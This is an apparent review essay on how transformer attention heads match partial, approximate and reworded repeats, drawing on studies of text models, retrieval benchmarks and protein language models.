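The models beat add-α smoothing, which ignores partial matches. This shows that they use partial matches, but not how well they use them. D'Angelo and colleagues did not use Jelinek–Mercer smoothing as a baseline, and the best possible predictor for hierarchical tables has no simple formula. It is therefore unknown whether the transformers smooth better than the classical methods that also use shorter contexts.

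The task also gave no basis for treating any two tokens as similar, since consistently relabeling the tokens in a sequence would leave it just as likely. D'Angelo and colleagues proved that, for the simplified architecture and a suitably symmetric starting point, idealized training preserves this symmetry. If the first layer copies tokens as described, the matching head can then only test whether tokens are identical. English lacks this symmetry, because "doctor" and "physician" appear in similar sentences while most pairs of words do not. The result therefore explains why these models test for identical tokens, but it gives no reason to expect the same of a model trained on ordinary text.

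### Earlier work on longer matches

Researchers had already seen transformers learn to match more than one token. *In-Context Language Learning* by Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on strings from randomly generated automata, machines that move between a few states and emit a symbol at each move. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, and the model had to predict which symbols could come next.

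In a transformer with eight layers of one head each, the heads in layers 2 and 3 both attended to the previous token. The layer 2 head gives each position information about the token before it, so the layer 3 head can fetch information about the token two places back. The layer 5 head, which Akyürek and colleagues call an n-gram head, then attended to whatever had followed earlier copies of the last two tokens. It did not seem to favour positions where the automaton that generated the tokens had been in the same state, so it was matching the tokens rather than the hidden process that produced them.

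The models' predictions also looked smoothed. Akyürek and colleagues measured the distance between sets of predictions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A 12-layer transformer's predictions were 0.36 from the true probabilities but only 0.21 from those of a model that counts what followed the last two tokens. They were closest, at 0.16, to those of a small network that received only each token's frequency overall, after the last token, and after the last two, and learned to combine these frequencies. The transformer's predictions resemble those of soft matching, but they don't show that a single head combines the frequencies. Several heads that each match exactly, but at different lengths, could give later layers the same information.

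Akyürek and colleagues then built such heads into language models. The added heads had fixed attention patterns and matched only exact sequences of one, two or three tokens. In a transformer with 340 million parameters, they lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error on ordinary text) from 16.96 to 15.82, or 6.7%. In another architecture, heads that matched one token lowered it by 0.7%, and a mix of heads for all three lengths lowered it by 2.6%. Longer matches are evidently useful in real text, and models of this size do not learn to use them fully on their own.

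*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) tracked training on tables with k = 2. Small attention-only transformers first predicted from overall frequencies, then from the latest token, and finally from the latest two, with long plateaus in between. Models with one head per layer never learned to use more than the latest token. This is consistent with a circuit that needs one copying head for each token it compares, unless it has enough layers to chain them, as the eight-layer model does.

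### Partial repeats in models trained on ordinary text

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* compared two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 small, 5.1 and 5.5. The researchers took real passages in which at least two tokens in a row repeated, then replaced the older of the last two tokens with a random one, so that only the latest token still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the token that followed the earlier occurrence fell from 55% to 5%, while head 5.5 still gave that token 43% of its attention. In terms of the formula, a match on the latest token is nearly enough for head 5.5 but not for head 5.1. A model with both kinds of head could respond to full and partial repeats without either head having to trade one off against the other.

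In the larger open model Mistral-7B, attention to the token after an earlier match increases with the length of the match. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, ran the model on passages from four novels and measured how much attention each head gave to that token, relative to what the head usually gives at that distance. Averaged over all 1,024 heads, the ratio was 1.71 after a match of one token, 3.80 after two and 4.6 after three or more. Of the 107 heads that responded strongly to a one-token match, 101 responded at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer matches.

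Oskin sees this as the same exponential weighting that D'Angelo and colleagues found, but the fit is loose. If every agreement had the same β, each would multiply the attention by the same factor, but here the second token more than doubles it and further tokens add only about a fifth. Different βs for different positions could produce this pattern. Oskin also counted only unbroken runs of matching tokens, so the figures do not show whether matches beyond a mismatched token also increase the attention.

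### Choosing between several matches

When a word has appeared several times with different continuations, a head has to favour some matches over others. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied how induction heads in layer 15 of the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B do this by repeating a phrase from *Richard III* seven times. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another mostly to the first, and a third about equally to all of them. When the researchers scrambled the word order of the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. Soft matching would have that effect, because scrambling keeps each word available as a match but changes the words before it.

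Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, built a harder version. They arranged eight random tokens in four different orders, repeated each order eight times and shuffled the repeats. A token can therefore have up to four different successors, and only the tokens before it show which one comes next. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all learned to predict these sequences from the prompt. Some induction heads in later layers came to attend to successors from the right order, while induction heads in earlier layers attended to all successors alike. When the researchers ablated every induction head, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest got much worse. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

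They then looked for the heads that supply the context. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, head 13-4 (layer 13, head 4) attends one token back, like an ordinary previous-token head. When they removed it, induction head 14-3, in the next layer, still attended mainly to successors but almost completely lost the ability to pick the right ones. This suggests that head 13-4 supplies more than the label an induction head needs to find successors, since losing only that label should have stopped head 14-3 from finding them. By layer 13, each token's vector already contains information about the tokens before it, so a head that attends one token back can bring forward a longer stretch of context. Akyürek and colleagues saw the same chaining in their eight-layer model. Removing all the heads that carried such context made every model's predictions much worse. The main results held in four other models,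 including Llama3.2-3B and Gemma2-2B.

Soft matching with fixed βs may not be the whole explanation. In a similar test by Saanum and Schulz, one head spread its attention evenly over the first few repetitions and began to favour the right ones only later. A fixed rule would favour the better match the first time it appeared. They suggested the head adjusts to its own prediction errors, but did not test this.

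Ordinary sentences are a bigger problem for an explanation based on partial repeats. Saanum and colleagues gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model a text that mentions visiting San Antonio to see the Alamo and San Francisco to see the Golden Gate Bridge, and ends with "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". A late induction head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early one attended about equally to both. The late heads also tended to favour the right word across 32 such prompts. But the final "San" follows "liked", and neither earlier "San" does. The Alamo is the clue that the next word should be "Antonio", but the first sentence mentions it after the city, so comparing the preceding tokens position by position would miss the connection.

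Oskin found something similar in Mistral-7B. He selected 16 heads that read from earlier occurrences of the current token and compared their choices with a rule that picks the occurrence with the longest run of matching tokens before it. The two agreed about half the time. In about a tenth of cases, only the heads' choice led to the word the model predicted, and in roughly four-fifths of those, the chosen occurrence followed a different word than the current token did. For example, the heads completed "to pay the" from "to tell the coach", earlier in the same scene. Soft matching could explain this choice because "to" also matches. It would have more trouble with "said the", which the heads completed from "said my convict to the sergeant", where only "the" matches in position. A learned measure of similarity over the previous eight tokens did no better overall than the longest-run rule. Oskin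 points out that cases where the rule fails will tend to have little overlap anyway, but the heads still chose correctly in them, using something other than a run of identical tokens.

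## Matching similar tokens and reworded passages

In soft context matching, each token still either matches exactly or not at all. Attention doesn't require this, because a head compares vectors rather than tokens. Two tokens with similar vectors get similar scores unless the head's matrices amplify the difference between those vectors.

### Why exact comparison is hard

Suppose the labels at two positions are the vectors for "physician" and "doctor", which differ by a small vector d. A head computes its keys by multiplying the labels by a matrix, W_K, so the two scores for a query q differ by only q · W_K d. To make this difference large, the head would have to amplify the direction of d. To match only identical tokens, it would have to do the same for every other pair of similar tokens.

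An attention head has too few dimensions to keep all tokens fully separate. In GPT-2 small, each head's queries and keys are lists of 64 numbers, while the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. A 64-dimensional space holds only 64 directions at right angles to one another, so most tokens must overlap with many others. However the 50,257 directions are arranged, the typical (root-mean-square) cosine similarity between two of them is at least about 0.125. An identical token can still score highest, but the head can't give every other token a score of zero. Overlap between "doctor" and "physician" probably does less harm than overlap between "doctor" and "budget", because similar words tend to follow "doctor" and "physician". Training is therefore somewhat more likely to leave similar tokens close together.

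Copied information has to pass through the same low-dimensional space. In a two-layer attention-only model with 32-dimensional heads, an earlier random pair AB makes B more likely when A appears again, but the size of the increase varies widely between tokens. The earlier pair also raises the probability of tokens whose vectors are near B's. Measured in log-odds relative to random tokens, these neighbours gain about half as much as B does.

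### A worked illustration

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a head gives each earlier position attention in proportion to e^(5 × similarity), where the similarity is between the current token and the token just before that position. One position has an identical predecessor (similarity 1.0), which gives it a weight of about 148 before rescaling. Another has a similar predecessor (0.8) and a weight of about 55. The other 100 have unrelated predecessors (0) and a weight of 1 each.

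| Positions available | Share for the identical match | Share for the similar match |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, similar and 100 unrelated | 49% | 18% |
| Similar and 100 unrelated | none present | 35% |
| Similar and 1,000 unrelated | none present | 5% |

The head copies mainly from the exact repeat when there is one and falls back on the similar passage when there isn't, without a mechanism for switching between them. This is the nearest-neighbour behaviour that Olsson and colleagues suggested. In the last row, each of the 1,000 unrelated positions gets almost no attention, but together they get 95% of it. A head that matches approximately could therefore copy from a similar passage in a short text but not in a long one.

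A larger multiplier would prevent that. With 20 instead of 5, the similar match gets more than 99.9% of the attention even among 1,000 unrelated positions. But if an identical match is also present, the similar one gets less than 2%.

### Learning from matches that are never exact

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal tested whether an induction circuit can form when no match is exact. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026), the "tokens" are vectors of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The last vector in each sequence, the query, is a noisy version of one earlier vector, which can be almost anywhere in the sequence:

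query = C × (hidden match) + noise.

The model has to output a fixed transformation of the vector that came right after the hidden match. C sets how closely the query resembles the match, and their correlation was between about 0.59 and 0.83 in the main experiments. The query has no correlation with any other vector, and every vector follows the same distribution, so the model can identify the match only by its resemblance to the query. The vectors are also new each time, so the model can't memorize which one follows which.

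Transformers with two or more layers learned the task. Their error stayed flat, then dropped suddenly and levelled off. A previous-token head and an induction head appeared during the drop. This happened in both GPT-2 and Llama 3 architectures with up to 32 layers. Every model that solved the task had both kinds of head. One-layer models never solved it.

Gonon and colleagues also ran the trained models on exactly repeated sequences, the standard test for induction heads. The heads scored close to 1, though the models had been trained only on approximate matches. This is direct evidence that a head can pass the exact-repeat test without needing exact repeats.

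However, the similarity in this task is very simple. In the main experiments, C shrinks every dimension by the same amount, so a model can find the match with ordinary dot products, without having to learn that words like "doctor" and "physician" have similar meanings.

The researchers then tested whether the circuit would work on other data. They froze all the layers of a trained model, replaced the parts that convert inputs into vectors and outputs into answers, and trained the new parts on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two characters with randomly assigned labels, then repeated one, and the model had to give its label. The model reached 99% accuracy on characters it hadn't trained on. To reach 90%, it needed at most a third of the computation that a model trained from scratch did. This shows that a circuit trained on noisy matches can transfer to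 a new kind of input. But the repeated character was always an exact copy of the earlier image, so the experiment doesn't show that the circuit can match two people's drawings of the same letter.

### Why hard selection can still be approximate

Gonon and colleagues also found that training favours hard selection, where nearly all the attention goes to one position. To analyse this mathematically, they simplified the task to exact matches and exact copies. They fixed the previous-token head and the output, and trained only W, the matrix that combines the induction head's queries and keys. The score for an earlier vector e(t) is e(t) · W × query, and the margin is the correct position's score minus a wrong position's score.

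They proved that, under certain conditions, W keeps growing while its direction approaches the one that gives the largest possible margin for its size. The main conditions are that training drives the error to zero and that certain terms in the gradient settle or fade. The attention on the correct position then approaches 100%. W grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of training steps. In some of their runs, W's direction had not reached the predicted one when training ended, and the cosine similarity between the two was between 0.8 and 0.95.

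A larger W has the same effect as a larger multiplier in the worked illustration. It concentrates attention on the highest-scoring position, but the token there doesn't have to be identical to the current token. In the full Gaussian task, trained heads put nearly all their attention on the right position even though it was never an exact match. Attention can therefore be "hard", meaning concentrated on one position, when the match is only "approximate", meaning the two tokens are similar but not identical.

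Hard selection makes sense in this task because exactly one earlier position is relevant. Spreading attention over several earlier passages gives better predictions when each provides some evidence, as in the tables D'Angelo and colleagues used to study soft context matching.

A head could still give similar tokens little attention if it had somewhere else to attend. Suppose the start-of-text token sets a threshold by getting the same score as a match with similarity 0.9. With a multiplier of 20, and ignoring all other positions, an identical match would get 88% of the attention but a similar one (0.8) only 12%. Oskin found that about 60% of all attention in Mistral-7B went to the start-of-text token and other positions that serve this purpose. How similar a match has to be may therefore depend on how strongly a head attends to these positions, as well as on how it represents words.

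A transformer can in principle use far more general measures of similarity than a dot product. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer without MLP layers can efficiently compare the last several tokens with earlier stretches of the same length. With MLP layers, it can do so using any mathematically well-behaved similarity function. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them.

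### How much similar passages help prediction

Matching similar passages is only useful if similar words tend to follow them. Kim, Mantena and colleagues measured this in *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (2024) by building a copying rule by hand. Their model searches its prompt in two ways. Exact matching looks for the current run of tokens earlier in the text and counts what followed it. Fuzzy matching compares the current passage with every earlier one and weights the token that followed each by how similar the two passages are.

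To measure similarity, the researchers trained a small neural network to imitate a large language model's next-token predictions. Two passages count as similar if the large model predicts similar next tokens after them. This definition is better suited to prediction than to capturing meaning. "The meeting is on" and "The party is on" could count as very similar because a day of the week might follow either, though they describe different events.

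Kim and colleagues found that fuzzy matching predicted the next token correctly 1.5 to 8.7 percentage points more often than exact matching alone. Their complete model, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, improved on other interpretable models by up to 25 points.

So copying from similar passages can help on real text, but some of the gain may come from what the similarity network learned from a large model about which words go together. The result also doesn't show that attention heads in ordinary language models use a similar rule, since Kim and colleagues designed this one.

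Oskin's study of Mistral-7B, from November 2026, found much less benefit from similarity. He compared rules for choosing which earlier occurrence of the current token to copy from. If "the" has appeared 20 times, each rule picks one occurrence and predicts the word that followed it. He measured how much each rule improved a simple forecaster's agreement with the model's own top prediction. He selected the heads using half of the text from four novels and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

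| How the rule chooses an earlier occurrence | Added agreement in the two tests, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.30 and 0.49 |
| The latest one | 0.59 and 0.74 |
| Four rules based on the preceding text | 0.83 to 0.96 |
| Where 16 selected attention heads attend | 1.56 and 1.60 |

One of the four text-based rules chose the occurrence with the longest run of identical tokens before it. Another sorted words into 256 classes and looked for the longest run of matching classes, so different words in the same class could match. A third used a learned measure of similarity over the previous eight tokens, and the fourth broke ties by recency. All four came within 0.1 point of one another, so allowing for similar words made almost no difference.

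Part of the reason is that every rule required the current token to match exactly. Similarity could help a rule choose between earlier occurrences of the same token, such as "the", but could not lead it to copy what followed "physician" when the current word was "doctor". Kim and colleagues allowed matches between different words like these, which are probably most useful when no exact repeat exists. The two studies also used different targets, because Kim and colleagues scored predictions against the actual next token and Oskin scored them against the model's prediction. The results are therefore compatible, and similarity can add useful places to copy from while adding little to the choice between exact matches.

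The attention heads did much better than any of the text-based rules, and adding them to the best rule gained about another 0.9 points. The heads may still match text loosely, even though the similarity of nearby words explains little of their matching.

### Finding a passage by its description

Rewording can remove the shared words altogether. Oskin tested this by planting a seven-digit code in a long document, together with a word that identifies it. He then asked for the code with either a verbatim question, which used the identifying word, or a descriptive question, which described the item without sharing any content word with it. A descriptive question might ask about "the pet" when the document mentions "the cat". The document also contained three decoys in the same format, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating the only code it found.

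| Question and distance to the item | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive, 1,000 tokens back | 95% | 89% | 99% |
| Descriptive, 5,000 tokens back | 63% | 44% | 84% |
| Descriptive, 20,000 tokens back | not reported | 17% | 75% |
| Descriptive, at long range | 7% | 9% | 0% |
| Verbatim, at long range | 89% | 94% | 94% |

Long range means about 32,000 tokens for Mistral-7B and 128,000 for the Llama models. The descriptive questions in the table came with a worked example near the end of the document. For Llama-3.1-8B, the surrounding text at long range differed from that at shorter distances, so its figures don't form a single curve. But in all three models, questions using the exact word still worked at a distance where descriptive questions almost never did.

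The worked illustration suggests one reason. An approximate match has a smaller lead over unrelated positions, so it should lose out to them sooner as the text gets longer. But crowding and distance don't seem to explain everything. When Oskin tested Mistral-7B with the planted passage nearer and fewer other passages competing for attention, the model answered 24 of 25 verbatim questions correctly, up from 20, but still only one of 25 descriptive questions.

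Letting the models name the described thing before answering helped much more. At long range, this raised Mistral-7B's score from 9 to 56 out of 81 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 13 to 61. When Oskin gave Llama-3.1-8B the correct name, it found the code all 59 times. The models could often work out which word the description referred to and use it to find the passage, so a correct answer to a reworded question can depend on an exact match with a word the model supplied itself.

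The failures at long range have little bearing on token-loss difference, which uses no tokens past the 500th. At 1,000 tokens, the models still answered about nine in ten descriptive questions. Approximate matching could therefore contribute to token-loss difference even if it fails across a whole book. The planted-code test is also harder in one respect than continuing a similar sentence, because the model has to work out what the description refers to.

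### Retrieval tests without shared words

Other researchers have tested larger models in a similar way. A common test of long-context models, called needle in a haystack, hides a fact in a long text and asks about it. The question often shares words with the fact, so a model can find the fact by literal matching. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed this shortcut with facts and questions connected only by association or general knowledge. One fact is that a character called Stuart has been vegan for years, and one question asks who cannot eat brandade. To answer, a model has to know that brandade contains fish and that vegans don't eat fish.

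The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, fell from 99.3% in short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Models did much better in long texts when Modarressi and colleagues restored words shared with the question. They did worse when an irrelevant sentence containing a word from the question was added, so the models followed literal overlap even when it was misleading.

Small models still score poorly on this test. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for two open models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On an ordinary question-answering test over the same lengths, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%.

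Adjusting Qwen2.5-7B's position encoding according to the question raised its score on the test without shared words from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens, and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. At least some of the failures therefore come from how models handle position, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has failed to represent two ideas as related.

Larger recent models do far better. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) adapted part of the NoLiMa test to texts of up to a million characters (roughly 200,000 tokens) and asked models to cite the lines that supported their answers. One-hop questions require one step of association, and two-hop questions, like the one about brandade, require two.

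| Model | Released | One-hop, 1 million characters | Two-hop, 1 million characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 81% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 94% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 100% | 93% |

These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's, because Banerjee and colleagues used only some of the original facts and changed the instructions. They do show that the collapse Oskin found in Mistral and Llama models is not a general limit on language models, because Gemini 3 Flash answered every one-hop question at a greater length than any Oskin tested with descriptions.

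High scores like these could come from several mechanisms. A head might match the vectors for "brandade" and "vegan" directly. Or earlier layers might add the information that vegans avoid fish to the vector for "vegan" and that brandade contains fish to the vector for "brandade", so that the head has a much simpler comparison to make. A model that reasons in writing before it answers might also write that brandade contains fish and that it needs to look for a vegan, then find "vegan" by exact matching, much as Oskin's models did after naming the described thing.

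A correct answer also doesn't have to involve an induction head. In "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years", the name comes before the clue. A head that matched "vegan" and copied the next token would produce "for". Some versions of the test put the name after the clue, but even then it need not be the next token. To find "Stuart", the model may rely on heads that collect information from a whole sentence, or on earlier layers that have already attached his name to the word "vegan".

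Wrong answers are just as ambiguous, because a model might not know what brandade is, might know but fail to find the passage, or might find it and give the wrong name. Modarressi and colleagues left the mechanism to further study, and Oskin didn't ablate any heads. To connect these scores to copying circuits, one could ablate the heads that pass the exact-repeat test, then compare how much accuracy drops on verbatim and descriptive questions about the same passages. If it dropped only on the verbatim questions, the model would have to be finding reworded passages without those heads.

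## A direct comparison of exact and approximate repeats in protein models

Testing whether a model uses the same components for exact and approximate repeats requires many examples of both and a way to measure how much an approximate repeat differs from an exact one. Proteins have an agreed scale for this, unlike ordinary text. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) uses protein repeats to compare the circuits involved in each case.

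A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard kinds. Errors in copying DNA sometimes duplicate a stretch of the chain, and the two copies then pick up different mutations. Some amino acids replace each other more readily than others because their chemistry is similar. BLOSUM62, a table from 1992, scores these substitutions based on patterns of evolution. It doesn't depend on any language model, whereas Kim and colleagues trained their measure of similar passages to imitate one.

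### Filling in a masked amino acid

Pomerants and colleagues studied two protein language models, ESM-3 (1.4 billion parameters) and ESM-C (600 million). Each token is one amino acid. The models read a whole sequence at once and learn by filling in masked tokens, so they can use the tokens on both sides of a gap. Every sequence in the study contained a segment that occurred exactly twice. The researchers masked one amino acid in one copy, and the model could find the answer in the other.

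They set three versions of this task:

- **Synthetic repeats:** sequences of 200 random amino acids containing two identical copies of a segment 10 to 30 long.
- **Identical repeats:** natural proteins with two identical copies of a segment.
- **Approximate repeats:** natural proteins in which up to half of the positions differ between the copies. The masked amino acid was always the same in both copies, but it was next to a position that differed.

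| Kind of repeat | ESM-3's accuracy | ESM-C's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Identical | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Approximate | 79.0% | 79.7% |

The scores for approximate repeats are averages over easy and hard cases. ESM-3's accuracy depended heavily on how long the repeat was:

| Positions that differ | Length 1–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
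| Up to 25% | 77% | 94% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| 25–50% | 45% | 63% | 85% | 92% | 96% |

ESM-C's figures were within six points of these. On long repeats, both models did almost as well as on exact copies, even when a quarter to half of the positions had changed. Most failures came from short repeats, where a few substitutions leave little to match.

### Measuring a circuit's faithfulness

In this study, a circuit is a set of attention heads and MLP layers that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) calls a circuit faithful if corrupting everything outside it doesn't change how the model does the task. Here, corrupting a component means activation patching, which replaces the component's activations with those from a second input, called the counterfactual.

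Pomerants and colleagues made their counterfactuals by replacing every amino acid in the unmasked copy with the one BLOSUM62 scores as its best substitute:

| Segment | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Copy with one amino acid masked | `RLRHQLSFYG_PFALG` |
| Other copy, original | `KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG` |
| Other copy, counterfactual | `RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA` |

The right answer is V. In the original, the two copies differ at the first position and just after the gap. The counterfactual changes the amino acid aligned with the gap from V to I and also changes its neighbours.

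The researchers estimated how much each component mattered by approximating the effect of swapping its original value for its counterfactual one. They then built circuits of increasing size, starting with the most important components. To test a circuit, they ran the model on the original sequence but gave every component outside the circuit its counterfactual value. The score is

faithfulness = (L_circuit − L_counterfactual) / (L_full − L_counterfactual),

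where each L is the average log probability of the correct amino acid. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the model does on the counterfactual, and 1 means it does as well as the full model. Suppose the full model gives V a probability of 90% and the counterfactual lowers this to 10%. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.85 would then give V about 65%. Pomerants and colleagues treated 0.85 as sufficient and looked for the smallest circuit that reached it, using 500 sequences to find the circuit and another 500 to test it. They repeated this five times with different sequences.

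A faithfulness score depends on how researchers corrupt the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined the GPT-2 circuit that identifies who receives something in a sentence. Its original score was 87%, but other reasonable methods put it well above 100%. The circuit matched the model on average but differed from it on many individual prompts.

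The choice of counterfactual also matters because it largely defines the task, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues point out in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind. Corruption removes only the information that differs between the original and counterfactual inputs. A neuron that responds equally to V and I has a similar value in both, so it may look unimportant even if the model uses it to match similar amino acids. The BLOSUM62 counterfactual could therefore understate the role of similarity.

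Pomerants and colleagues compared their counterfactual with others, including one that shuffled the unmasked copy and one that masked it completely. The alternatives generally produced larger circuits that contained most of the same components. A circuit's size therefore depends partly on the choice of counterfactual, but its core is fairly stable.

### Which circuits work on the other task

In ESM-3, the circuits for synthetic and identical repeats needed about 14% of the model's components, and the circuit for approximate repeats needed about 17%. Pomerants and colleagues took this as a sign that approximate repeats require additional processing. But in ESM-C, all three circuits needed about 25%.

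Even in ESM-3, the difference in size is weak evidence of a different mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from an exact repeat, using five language models. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger, but connections found only with rare tokens or only with common ones were useful for both. The researchers concluded that structural differences between circuits don't show that the computations differ, and recommended testing each circuit on the other conditions too.

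Pomerants and colleagues tested whether circuits found for one type of repeat also work on other types. The approximate-repeat circuit worked on synthetic and identical repeats, but the circuits for those two tasks did not fully recover performance on approximate repeats. They scored each transferred circuit relative to the circuit they had found for the target task. The approximate-repeat circuit scored above 1 on exact repeats, meaning it did better than the circuits found using exact repeats.

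The ESM-C result makes it less likely that circuit size explains this asymmetry, because that model's circuits for exact and approximate repeats were about the same size and the result was just as lopsided. Size could explain the ESM-3 result alone, since a circuit with more components can do more. Together, the two models are good evidence that exact and approximate repeats share a core mechanism and that approximate repeats need something more.

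The test can't show whether the shared components are connected in the same way for each task. The researchers kept or corrupted whole components, so a component in the circuit kept all its connections to other components in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all of a component's outgoing connections made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than keeping only the selected connections.

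### How the models find and copy the answer

To see what the extra components might do, Pomerants and colleagues took the approximate-repeat circuit apart. They kept the attention heads that appeared in at least four of the five runs, then grouped them by where they attend and what they write:

| Type of head | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to a fixed distance before or after the current position | 99 | 62 |
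| Favours particular amino acids | 43 | 28 |
| Induction head | 7 | 12 |

An induction head in a text model, as in the "Aunt Sally" circuit, can use the current token to look for an earlier match. A protein model can't do this at a masked position, because the mask is the same token whatever amino acid it hides. The model has to recognize the position by its surroundings. A single neighbour wouldn't be enough, because each of the 20 amino acids appears about ten times in a random sequence of 200.

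The fixed-distance heads supply these surroundings. They resemble previous-token heads, but they attend in both directions and over various distances. In the example above, they could bring the G before the gap and the P after it into the vector at the masked position. In the other copy, they could bring the G and A around the V into the vector at the V.

MLP layers also process the amino acids before most of the matching takes place. The circuit includes nearly all of these layers, but about 3% of the neurons in each recovered most of its performance in ESM-3, and about 7% did in ESM-C. Many of the important neurons respond to a single amino acid, and others to a group that BLOSUM62 treats as interchangeable, such as D, E and N. In ESM-3, neurons that encode similarity matter most in the early layers. These neurons could make the surroundings of two aligned positions look alike even where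 the amino acids differ.

The models also distinguish between similar amino acids. One neuron in ESM-3 responds positively to F and negatively to Y, though the two often replace each other. A model should treat F and Y as similar when looking for the other copy of a repeat, but it still has to tell them apart to predict the right one.

Next come the induction heads, of which ESM-3 has seven, in layers 23 to 42 of 48, counting from zero. They attend from the masked position to the aligned position in the other copy. A text model's induction head attends one place after the match, but these heads attend to the matching position itself because it holds the answer. They then raise the probability of the amino acid at that position, and are the first group of components to favour the correct answer directly.

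Later MLP layers adjust the probabilities further, and the heads that favour particular amino acids contribute a smaller adjustment. In ESM-3, the last MLP layer seems to lower the model's confidence in the correct answer, whereas ESM-C's final layers raise it. In both models, neurons that respond to repeated regions often make the correct answer less likely.

This order suggests that much of the tolerance for substitutions arises before the induction heads act. Earlier layers have already encoded each position's neighbours and chemistry, so the induction heads can match approximate copies while comparing positions in the usual way. This is a concrete example of Olsson and colleagues' 2022 suggestion that a head's matching depends on the output of earlier layers.

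The evidence for this is stronger in ESM-3. Pomerants and colleagues estimated how strongly each group of components affects the others. The initial token vectors scored only 0.82 for their direct effect on the induction heads, compared with 11.75 for the MLP layers and 24.72 for the fixed-distance heads. In ESM-C, the initial vectors had a relatively strong direct effect on the induction heads, so those heads may do more of the comparison themselves.

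Pomerants and colleagues did not test whether removing only the similarity neurons would make the models fail on approximate repeats but not on exact ones. They also analysed neurons only on approximate repeats, so the same neurons might matter just as much when the copies are identical. They call the sequence of steps a plausible path.

### Similar amino acids or enough identical ones

A model could handle substitutions without detecting which amino acids are similar. The soft context matching that D'Angelo and colleagues described would be enough, because it tolerates some mismatches, even though it treats every substitution as a complete mismatch. The extra components for approximate repeats might gather a wider stretch of context instead of detecting similar amino acids.

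An experiment on the models' failures bears on this. Pomerants and colleagues took natural proteins with identical repeats of length 10, 20 or 30, using 40 examples of each. They gradually replaced amino acids in the unmasked copy with likely substitutes, but left the one aligned with the gap unchanged. The right answer was therefore always available to copy, and only the matching became harder. They then estimated how much the induction heads contributed to the prediction. The contribution held steady or even rose at first, then fell sharply:

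| Repeat length | Share replaced when the contribution falls | Identical positions left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30–40% | 6–7 |
| 20 | about 70% | about 6 |
| 30 | 75–80% | 6–8 |

The last column follows from the other two. The share of substitutions the heads can tolerate varies widely with length, but the number of identical positions left at the drop hardly varies. This would be expected if the heads needed roughly six or seven identical positions, however many others had changed. The thresholds are approximate and there are only three lengths, so the pattern could be a coincidence. But similarity isn't needed to explain it, because the experiment used only similar amino acids as replacements and didn't compare them with dissimilar ones.

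In the checks on counterfactuals, replacing half of the unmasked copy with the least similar amino acids hurt ESM-3's predictions nearly as much as replacing all of it. Replacing half with the most similar amino acids was not among the five changes that Pomerants and colleagues listed as doing comparable damage, so similarity probably matters. However, these replacements could also change the amino acid aligned with the masked position, so some of the difference may come from what the model copied rather than how well it matched the two copies.

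The similarity neurons are suggestive too, though there is reason for some caution about their labels. The researchers assigned each neuron to the concept that fitted it best, and 110 of the available concepts were BLOSUM62 groups, many of them overlapping. When they repeated the search using shuffled repeats as the counterfactual, 73.5% of the neurons were again linked to BLOSUM62 or other biological groups, so the neurons are not just a product of using BLOSUM62 to build the counterfactuals.

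### What carries over to text models

Insertions and deletions were much harder for the models than substitutions. When the copies also contained insertions or deletions and the masked position was next to a gap in the alignment, accuracy was only 42.9% for ESM-3 and 48.1% for ESM-C. Performance was also unstable, so Pomerants and colleagues left these repeats out of the circuit analysis. A missing amino acid shifts everything after it by one place, so heads that attend at fixed distances could attend to the wrong position. Rewording a sentence usually adds or removes words, so it often resembles this case more than the substitutions the researchers analysed.

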